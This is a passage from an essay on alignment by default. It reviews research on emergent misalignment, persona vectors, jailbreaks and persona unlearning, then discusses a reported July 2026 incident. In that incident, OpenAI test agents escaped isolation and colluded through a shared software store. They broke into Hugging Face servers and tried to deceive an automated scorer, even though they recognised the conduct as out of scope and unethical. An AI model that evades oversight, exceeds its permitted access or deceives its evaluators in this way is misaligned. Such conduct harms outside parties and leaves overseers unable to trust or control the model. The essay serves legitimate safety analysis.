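Vetter and colleagues found something similar in four open models. Bad training strengthened features for sarcasm, deception, manipulation and characters from jailbreaks. Strengthening a single feature in a well-behaved model produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and steering misaligned models reduced their misalignment to nearly its original rate. Chen and colleagues found directions for traits, known as persona vectors. Adding or subtracting one also changes how much emergent misalignment appears, during training and afterwards.

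Bad training also weakens some features. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025), Tom Dupré la Tour found that many of the features whose activity fell most had to do with answering questions and giving advice. The one that fell furthest is normally most active at the marker that opens each assistant reply. Restoring it cut misalignment to below 1% in all the misaligned models without making them incoherent.

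However, weakening these assistant features in the original model did little harm. Dupré la Tour concludes that the villain features drive misalignment, while the assistant features protect against it. If that is right, a model that loses some of its Assistant character doesn't become malicious unless something also strengthens a harmful character. Harmful schemes are therefore harder to reach than they would be if every departure from the Assistant led to one.

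### The same code with a different request

Betley and colleagues also ran a version of their experiment in which the code was the same but the user asked for insecure code, for example to teach a security class. The fine-tuned model did not become broadly misaligned. They suggest that the model generalizes more from the intention the assistant seems to have than from the content of its answers.

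The persona selection model explains this with the same kind of calculation as the one about cues. Suppose a malicious programmer leaves a security hole in half of his answers, and a helpful one does so by accident in 5%. Each insecure answer that nobody asked for then multiplies the odds of the malicious character by 10. If the user has asked for insecure code, both programmers would supply it, say 90% of the time. The multiplier is then 1, and even thousands of examples leave the odds where they were. (The numbers are invented.)

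Marks and colleagues describe how developers can use this deliberately through inoculation prompting, which rewrites training prompts so that an undesirable answer becomes acceptable. But somebody has to notice which answers are undesirable, and a developer who doesn't know that a batch of medical answers is wrong has no reason to rewrite the prompts. Like adding stories about good AIs, inoculation prompting is also special alignment work. Still, the finding behind it supports optimism about alignment by default. Ordinary training data contain many examples of people doing odd things because someone asked them to, and these give a model little reason to adopt a bad character.

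Good examples also seem to have more effect than bad ones. According to Betley and colleagues, Wang's group found that at least 75% of the examples had to be insecure code before misalignment emerged. Suppose each bad example adds x to the log-odds of a malicious character and each good one subtracts y. If the total effects balance at the threshold, then 0.75x = 0.25y, so y = 3x, and one good example cancels three bad ones. This estimate is crude because the effects of training examples don't add up so neatly, and the threshold may differ for other kinds of data.

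### Asking a model to play the part

A user can also tell a model what character to be. In *LLM Persona Unlearning*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of system prompts, one asking for a bad trait and the other for its good counterpart, and asked models the same questions under both. Another model scored how strongly each answer showed the requested trait. The table shows their results for unmodified models, converted to a scale from 0 (no sign of the trait) to 100 (the trait dominates).

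| Bad trait / good counterpart | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Qwen 3.5, 9 billion | Gemma 4, 12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic / honest and supportive | 96.4 / 71.9 | 99.5 / 81.0 | 99.8 / 80.7 |
| Makes things up / admits uncertainty | 86.9 / 68.5 | 94.8 / 87.2 | 92.1 / 81.9 |
| Impolite / respectful | 96.3 / 74.6 | 100 / 74.2 | 100 / 72.0 |
| Apathetic / caring | 58.8 / 78.6 | 78.5 / 92.4 | 66.6 / 87.3 |

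One instruction was enough to bring out either good or bad traits. Most of the bad traits scored higher, but that doesn't necessarily mean the models adopt them more easily. Rudeness is easy to spot, while a respectful answer may look like any ordinary answer, so a judge could score it lower.

Sycophancy and rudeness are a long way from malice, and models seem to play villains less well. Li and colleagues needed 400 usable pairs of answers for each trait, and a pair was usable only if both answers showed the requested trait and made sense. They describe adapting the prompts and adding instructions only for their fifth trait, "evil", because the first attempt yielded too few pairs. Some models probably held back from the evil role or played it badly.

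When a model does take on the role, its preferences change as well as its tone. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, repeatedly offered two models a choice between two tasks and used the choices to estimate how much each model favoured each task, both as the Assistant and in other roles. Using only the Assistant's choices, they also trained a probe, a simple formula that predicts these preferences from the model's internal activity.

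The evil character's preferences correlated slightly negatively with the Assistant's (−0.146), which is far from a full reversal. This may be partly because many of the tasks involved mathematics and programming, where an evil character's preferences needn't differ much from anyone else's. The reversal was clearer on pairs of harmful and harmless tasks. In Gemma 3 27B, the probe scored the harmless task higher when the model was the Assistant and the harmful task higher when it was the evil character.

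The probe also predicted the evil character's preferences (a correlation of 0.243), although Gilg and colleagues had trained it only on the Assistant. If it had only been predicting what the Assistant likes, the correlation would have been negative. So the two characters partly share a representation of wanting to do a task, and the role changes which tasks it applies to. When the researchers pushed the model along this direction in open conversation, the evil character became more evil. The same push changed the Assistant's behaviour but didn't make it measurably more evil. A model therefore needn't learn a new system of evaluation to play a villain, which may be part of why the role is so easy to reach.

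The result also matters for safety tools, because a probe that detects bad intentions in the Assistant might classify them as good when the model is playing another character.

### Does an aligned character also have to be dominant?

In 2023, Wolf and colleagues proved, under some assumptions, that if a model has any chance of showing a behaviour, then some prompt makes that behaviour more likely, and longer prompts can raise the chance further. A participant in a forum discussion of jailbreaks said the theorem showed that the chance can get arbitrarily close to 1, but withdrew the claim after rereading the paper. Another participant objected that such prompts don't make defence hopeless, since every password-protected system has an input that opens it and is still secure if finding that input takes too much effort. The theorem supports the idea that a harmful scheme can be reached with finite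 effort, but how much effort developers can make it take is a practical question.

Andréoletti (2026) argues in *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* that if alignment by default works anywhere, it should work for the rule against helping people cause obvious, serious harm. The rule is simple, it appears throughout human writing, developers reinforce it heavily, and AI companies have strong commercial reasons to make it hold. Yet people find ways around it within days of a new model's release. Andréoletti attributes this to safety training, which taught models narrow substitutes for a rule they probably understand. These substitutes give the right refusals only in situations like those in training.

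One commenter replied that this treats the model as a single agent, when it simulates many characters. Asking whether the whole model is aligned is then like asking whether the human race is left-handed. On this view, many jailbreaks replace the Assistant with another character and leave the Assistant's values unchanged.

Andréoletti accepted the distinction and restated the argument using it. The whole system has to be safe, so alignment by default must predict that developers can easily train an aligned character and easily make it so dominant that in practice no other character appears, even when a user tries to bring one out. Andréoletti takes jailbreaks as strong evidence against easy dominance. They are weaker evidence against the ease of training an aligned character, since only some of them work on the Assistant itself. The commenter agreed about dominance and added that long emotional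 conversations can also displace the Assistant, but pointed to the Assistant Axis as a sign of progress.

The commenter defended the Assistant's character, though. Some jailbreaks use a false story in which helping would be the right thing to do. The commenter argued that an assistant that falls for the story is gullible, and that the story works only because the assistant has some moral sense to appeal to. Another participant doubted that most jailbreaks work this way, since some are text that means nothing to a person and so can't persuade anyone. Neither had figures, but the commenter suggested that collections of real jailbreaks could show how common each kind is.

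Jailbreaks are good evidence that a determined person can get a harmful *answer* out of a model, but weaker evidence that the person can get it to adopt a harmful *scheme*. Betley and colleagues compared their insecure-code models with models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. The insecure-code models showed broad malice but usually still refused explicitly harmful requests, while the compliant models showed no similar malice. Giving dangerous help and being broadly malicious can therefore occur separately.

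The comparison with good schemes is also uneven, because many people search for prompts that defeat a well-behaved model and share the ones that work. Hardly anyone searches as hard for prompts that make a badly behaved model good, so nobody knows how easy those are to find. Andréoletti's requirement of dominance is fair for a system that anyone can use, but it is stricter than alignment in ordinary use requires, since most people aren't trying to displace the Assistant.

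Harmful and good schemes differ less in how hard they are to bring out than in how much weight they start with. A single instruction brings out everyday vices about as easily as the matching virtues. Outright malice seems to take somewhat more, either a better prompt or fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of harmful behavior that nobody requested, without a larger number of good examples mixed in. Anyone who can fine-tune a model can do this fairly easily, and a developer with a bad dataset can do it by accident.

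### How long a scheme stays in use

Training can also reverse emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o that had learned to write insecure code and trained it on good examples, and after 200 of them their test no longer detected any misalignment. Good examples from an unrelated subject also helped. The bad dataset had 6,000 examples, but fewer might have been enough. The bad training had also weakened the Assistant's features without erasing them, which made the Assistant easier to restore. The two numbers therefore don't show that the good scheme is thirty times easier to reach.

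Further training can also weaken a good scheme. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on chemistry answers from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site where readers vote on the replies. The lowest-rated answers produced broad misalignment, and the highest-rated ones did too, to a smaller degree. Well-liked chemistry answers probably don't evoke a villain, so a likelier explanation is forgetting, in which new training overwrites some of what post-training had taught. Zhang and colleagues also cite a 2023 finding that harmless further training can make a model somewhat less safe. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on data that people had written, broad misalignment appeared only if the models had become slightly incoherent or were slightly misaligned to begin with.

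So some of what looks like a model starting to use a harmful scheme may be the Assistant fading. The distinction matters more to a developer, who would treat the two problems differently, than to a user who gets a bad answer.

A model can stop using a scheme and still be able to return to it. Li and colleagues tried to remove bad characters from models, so that even a direct instruction would no longer bring them out. Standard methods for making models forget mostly failed. One made Llama 3.1 much less likely to reproduce the rude answers in the data, but the model was still nearly as rude, using different words. Two others seemed to work, but the output had broken down so badly that the judge could assess only 19 and 3 of 250 answers.

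The paper's own method compares the model's internal state when a prompt asks for the bad trait with its state when a prompt asks for the good one. It then trains the model until the first kind of prompt moves its state no further towards the bad trait than the second kind does. Impoliteness in Llama 3.1 dropped from 96.3 to 0 on the scale in the table. The model's average score on four tests of general ability also fell, from about 69 to 64.

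Some of the removed characters could be brought back. Li and colleagues had another model rewrite each request five times to draw out the old trait, and counted only the worst answer. Sycophancy rose from 0.5 to 24.5 on the same scale, and making things up rose from 9.5 to 29.5. The evil character stayed at 8.5, and rudeness didn't return at all. These tests changed only the prompts. Further training might bring back a suppressed villain too, since 200 training examples can bring back a suppressed Assistant.

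Within a single conversation, the good scheme has an advantage unrelated to its content. People mostly ask for ordinary work, which tends to bring a model back to the Assistant, as it did with Qwen after it had acted as an insider dealer. But Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the Assistant, and a user who keeps supplying the wrong cues can hold a model away from it.

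The Assistant therefore persists better in everyday use, but its advantage shrinks when someone keeps training the model. A little further training can weaken either kind of scheme but usually doesn't remove it, so a later prompt or dataset can bring it back. Removing a harmful scheme takes deliberate work, and even then it may partly return.

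## How much optimism does each picture support?

Alignment by default faces different difficulties under the averaged and switchable pictures. The table compares how well each of the five premises behind the arguments for alignment by default holds up when a model has one blended scheme and when it has many.

| Premise | One blended scheme (averaged) | Many schemes (switchable) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A good scheme is present | Doubtful, because the blend may match nobody or favour those who write most | Likely, because decent people have written a great deal |
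| 2. Something can point to it | Easier, because there is only one to find | Harder, because training has to single it out |
| 3. No rival fits the feedback as well | Rivals come mostly from raters' habits | Rivals also include flatterers, partisans and other groups' schemes |
| 4. It becomes the default | Almost automatic | Depends on post-training |
| 5. It stays in use | Almost automatic | Depends on the conversation and on later training |

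On the averaged picture, a model has only one version of "good." If developers find where the network represents it and that version is a poor one, they would have to teach the model a new scheme, whereas on the switchable picture they might be able to select another version.

Failures should also be easier to notice in a model with one scheme. It would use a bad blend in every conversation, so ordinary testing should expose it. A switchable model can pass the same tests and misbehave later, as the models with a hidden trigger word did. But its mistakes may be easier to correct, as the quick reversal of emergent misalignment suggests.

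### A break-even sum

Wentworth's 2020 figures, 70% for a simple embedding of human values and 10–20% for the rest, allow a rough comparison. Taking the middle of the second range,

0.7 × 0.15 = 0.105

Now suppose that a model with many schemes has a good one among them with probability 0.95. Let s be the chance that training selects this scheme and the model then keeps to it. The switchable picture is the more hopeful one only if

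0.95 × s > 0.105, which means s > 0.11

The sum is only an illustration. Nobody has measured these probabilities, and the 0.95 is invented.

Better odds of having a good scheme add little to the total chance of success. Even if a good scheme were certain to be present, Wentworth's total would rise only from 10.5% to 15%. Suppose that a model can switch between schemes and that training selects the good one 15% of the time, the same figure as Wentworth's. If the model then keeps to it with probability 0.9, the total is 12.8%, which is higher than Wentworth's. If it keeps to it with probability 0.6, the total is 8.6%. The switchable picture does worse than Wentworth's once the risk of switching away exceeds about a quarter.

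The comparison is fair only if the factors mean the same thing on both sides. Wentworth's 0.7 is for a simple embedding. A model can much more easily have a good scheme in the weaker sense that it could write a decent person's lines if prompted well. So the 0.95 has to mean that a good scheme is present in a form that training can find. Otherwise, s should be lower to account for the difficulty of finding it.

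Wentworth treats human values as one thing for training to find, so his figures stand in for the averaged picture, though he wasn't defending it either. Someone who thinks a model blends everyone's values should also estimate the chance that the blend is good. If that chance is 0.8, the total falls to 8.4% and the break-even value of s to about 0.09.

The second factor has to cover the same period as the Wentworth figure it is compared with. His 0.15 applies to the first AI that seems to do what people want, and he roughly halved his total to allow for its successors. If s includes staying aligned through generations of AI, the comparison should be with about 5%, and the break-even value also falls by about half. If s covers only ordinary use of one model, 0.11 is the right figure.

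Finally, Wentworth's figures are for trial and error alone. Companies have put a lot of deliberate alignment work into today's assistants, so the assistants' good behaviour isn't direct evidence that s is high.

### Are human values a good target?

Both totals rest on the assumption that it would be good to have an AI that does roughly what people want. Dale and Saad (2024) doubt this in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*. They think that aligning AI with human preferences "could just as easily cause catastrophe as prevent it", given that some people are sadists and given humanity's moral record.

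Their main concern is evolutionary debunking arguments, which challenge values on the basis of where they came from. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that somebody gave you a pill to make you believe it. The belief could still be true by luck, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. In these arguments, natural selection is like the pill, because it shaped people's values according to what helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, whether or not those values were correct. Some philosophers use this reasoning against particular values, such as the desire for retribution or the habit of favouring one's own species, and others use it against all moral values.

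On the averaged picture, a model inherits a mistaken value to the extent that the people who wrote its training text hold it. If most of them care too little about animals, the blended scheme undervalues animals too. A switchable model also has the schemes of people who criticise that value, but ordinary raters are unlikely to select them. Dale and Saad say it would be foolhardy to rest a high-stakes decision on how an untrained adult responds to a debunking argument.

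Debunking arguments pose a dilemma for any AI that learns by imitating people, which is roughly what pretraining involves. If the people it imitates don't respond well to these arguments, the AI won't learn to. If developers want to train it only on people who do, they have to decide who those people are, and the experts disagree. Even if the experts agreed, there would probably be too few examples to train a large model.

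These arguments could also lead an AI to abandon a good scheme after training. Dale and Saad imagine an AI that correctly learns to give up a prejudice because it came from tribal instincts, then applies the same reasoning to the belief that friends and family matter. They think it safer for an AI to change its values too little than too much, because a bad response to such arguments could make a safe AI dangerous, while even a perfect response wouldn't make a dangerous AI safe.

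Dale and Saad acknowledge that debunking arguments are extremely controversial. The most ambitious ones, whose conclusion is that all our values are hopelessly mistaken, don't help a developer choose a target, because they count against every alternative too. The narrower arguments should reduce optimism more, since someone can accept them and still have values with which to judge the result. The stakes also matter. Dale and Saad see nothing wrong with a personal assistant that follows its owner's preferences if it can affect only the owner, but they object to a system with that design having power over all of humanity's future.

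Their own proposal suits the switchable picture. They would give power to a parliament of AIs with different outlooks, which could act only when its members largely agreed. In their example, three copies of GPT-4, fine-tuned to argue as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a defender of common-sense morality, read fabricated evidence that debunks the belief that early death is bad. They vote on whether to kill someone in exchange for a slightly larger budget. The AIs aren't told that the victim is hypothetical. If the rules require consensus, one vote against would block the killing.

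A model that can play many characters could easily supply the parliament's members, but copies of one network may share its weaknesses. Suppose each of three members would wrongly approve a killing 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three approve it once in a thousand votes. If they always make the same mistake, the parliament is no safer than one AI. Dale and Saad also worry that members could collude even if told to vote independently. Requiring agreement is also a bad idea where doing nothing is dangerous, as when driving on a motorway.

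### Goals that come from no character

The second problem for both pictures is that a model's goals may not come from any scheme it learned from people. Marks and colleagues describe agency as having preferences about the future, reasoning about the consequences of actions, and acting to bring about the preferred outcome. They ask whether someone who fully understood the Assistant's beliefs and goals would ever be surprised by what the system did. On the shoggoth view, that person would sometimes be surprised, because the network has aims of its own.

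More post-training would affect their two reasons for tracing most of a model's goals to its characters differently. The first reason is that post-training mainly draws out what a model already has. They expect this to become less true if post-training is massively scaled up, because the model would have more opportunities to learn new things, including goals.

They are less sure how growth will affect the second claim, that training tends to reuse the characters a network can already play. Almost all post-training for assistants consists of conversations and rewards what a helpful, knowledgeable person might say, so a human character fits it well. That character might fit badly if developers trained models on data from industrial sensors, or to run the machinery of hundreds of factories directly. But each generation of models leaves behind text about AI assistants that the next generation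 learns from, so later models may have a ready-made character to use even in unfamiliar work.

This multiplies both sides of the break-even sum by the same factor. If there is a 70% chance that a model's goals come from what it learned about people, Wentworth's total falls from 10.5% to about 7.4%, and the switchable total falls in the same proportion. The break-even value stays at 0.11, so the chance that the goals come from elsewhere makes both pictures less hopeful without favouring either.

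### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

*Alignment By Default?*, a 2026 essay from the Cosmos Institute, also appeals to the record so far. It argues that if we could infer nothing about a model's goals from its intelligence, we should have seen more clear cases of catastrophic misalignment "in real world deployment", and it says that, as of its publication, we had not.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent here is a model that works through a task on its own by running commands on a computer. The test, ExploitGym, requires agents to retrieve a secret code, or "flag", by exploiting one particular security flaw in a program. The instructions ruled out any other method. But ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be exploited in the intended way.

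In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), from the AI evaluator METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reconstructed what happened next. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but some of those with impossible tasks found a way to leave messages in a shared software store. Roughly 1,200 agents used the store as a message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

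Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the flags without exploiting anything, and they could have submitted those flags for full marks. But they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and catch them, so they began looking for ways to deceive it. The attack on Hugging Face seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the scorer worked.

Taken literally, the Institute's remark still holds. OpenAI stresses that the break-in came from internal testing with certain safeguards switched off, and that the model behind most of it was a research prototype never intended for release. It also says the guardrails on its public products would have detected the activity. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories. This is a serious crime when people do it, but the harm fell far short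 of the disasters the Institute had in mind.

The remark is weaker evidence for alignment by default than it seems, though, because public products come with monitors, filters and standing instructions, all of which take special effort. Good behavior in deployment is therefore partly due to these safeguards. A model tested without some of them is closer to what training alone produces, so its behavior should count for more.

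OpenAI had asked the agents in the hacking test to break into software, which may make the test a poor guide to a model's ordinary character, but similar behaviour had appeared in other tasks. OpenAI reports that on May 8 an agent that couldn't finish a spreadsheet task without internet access tried to get it by compromising the software store. Four days later, another agent needed a missing protein file and left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. The research prototype also isn't a clear example of ordinary training, because OpenAI redacted some details of how it trained the model.

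### Did the agents behave like people?

Much of the agents' behaviour resembled that of students who discover that an exam is impossible and start cheating together. They greeted the message board with great excitement, asked one another for help, and divided up the work and quarrelled over it. Some became recruiters and persuaded agents whose own tasks were nearly over to sacrifice those tasks in experiments for the group. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents realised that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope and unethical but joined anyway, partly because they were inclined to help their "peers". At least one agent judged the activity malicious and refused to take part.

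Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account of the break-in, also saw nothing sinister in the agents' motives. Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". On this reading, the break-in supports the Institute's claim that models inherit "all of us", including how people behave when they have an impossible job and poor supervision.

It also supports the switchable picture. The agents had a scheme that classed the attack as wrong, and they applied it well enough to say so in their reasoning, but they then acted on something else.

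On another reading, the resemblance to people is superficial. A language model reasons in words it learned from people, so it would express excitement and team spirit in human terms whatever caused its behavior. The agents' behavior was also oddly disproportionate. Hundreds of them worked for days to fool a scorer that didn't exist, and some ruined their own attempts in order to help a group that would disappear when the test ended. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in. It is hard to imagine that share of an ordinary company's employees joining a break-in at another company. However, the agents were mostly copies of one model, so a weakness in one was likely to be shared by nearly all.

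Training could explain the teamwork without any appeal to character. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate on certain tasks. OpenAI also says it trained the research model while agents could use an earlier message board and reach the internet by accident. If using the board and the internet helped agents complete tasks, training may have rewarded it. Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate how the behaviour arose, because their agreement with OpenAI didn't cover that.

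Their evidence may also make the agents look more human than they were. The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and the investigators warn that its summaries may be too charitable.

The two readings are compatible. Training could have strengthened a character who is loyal to teammates and hates to give up, which would explain both the human motives and the near-unanimity. On either reading, knowing that they were doing wrong did not restrain most of the agents.

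The failure rate depends on which agents one counts. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of them. But most of the others never found the message board. Among agents active on it during the attack, fewer than one in ten held back. The second figure matters more for the value of s if future agents will often work alongside copies of themselves, and the first matters more if they will mostly work alone. The incident also bears on Dale and Saad's parliament, since these agents found each other despite OpenAI's attempt to keep them apart. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot.

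### Does a safe AI have to be human-like?

Joe Carlsmith took up this question in a December 2025 talk, responding to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that superintelligent AIs with alien drives would leave a world worthless to people. He works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself.

Carlsmith finds it plausible that AIs will be alien in some ways, although he thinks their training on human text counts against it. He denies that disaster follows. He says the argument for disaster is about an AI that rules the universe, and he wouldn't trust a human in that position either. He thinks developers should aim for AIs that follow instructions safely, which doesn't require an AI to share all of people's values.

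Carlsmith compares AIs to programs that classify images. Such a program can label a slightly altered photograph of a gorilla a "school bus", which no person would do, yet still do well on most new photographs. An AI could likewise be strange in some situations and still behave well in the ones that matter. Carlsmith adds that, although there is an old argument that an AI's values must be exactly right, he knows of no good comparable argument that an AI must be exactly right to accept correction.

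If he is correct, the first factor in the break-even sum can be higher on both pictures. A "good scheme" only has to include following instructions and refusing certain actions, such as resisting shutdown. An averaged model could have such a scheme even if its blend of moral views matched nobody's. Carlsmith compares the refusals to those of an honest person who won't lie now, even to prevent five lies later.

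He also describes how such refusals can fail. If an AI badly wants some result and one route to it is forbidden, it may look for the nearest route that isn't. The July agents did worse, because they understood the rule about how to obtain the flag, broke it, and looked for ways to hide that they had. Clearer instructions wouldn't have solved the problem. The agents were only trying to pass a test.

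Carlsmith complained that people count every misbehaving AI as evidence for their fears and ignore the well-behaved ones. He also said he would worry if an AI concluded that it was an alien with different values and should therefore take over, but he hadn't yet seen this happen. In July, Wijk and colleagues described agents that aimed to fool a scorer, but none that reasoned like Carlsmith's alien. This is limited comfort, because they didn't examine whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances.

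Being human-like wouldn't make an AI safe either. People don't let others shut them down, and Carlsmith points out that a person in an AI's position would be in a deeply abnormal situation. Marks and colleagues worry that if the Assistant is modelled on people and has reason to think its developers have mistreated it, the network may portray it as resentful, and such a character might sabotage its developers' work.

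Carlsmith advises getting to know an AI at one level of ability before giving it more options, and not increasing its ability and its options at the same time. OpenAI was in the middle of such testing in July. The agents obtained internet access and a way to talk to one another, though OpenAI hadn't decided to give them either.
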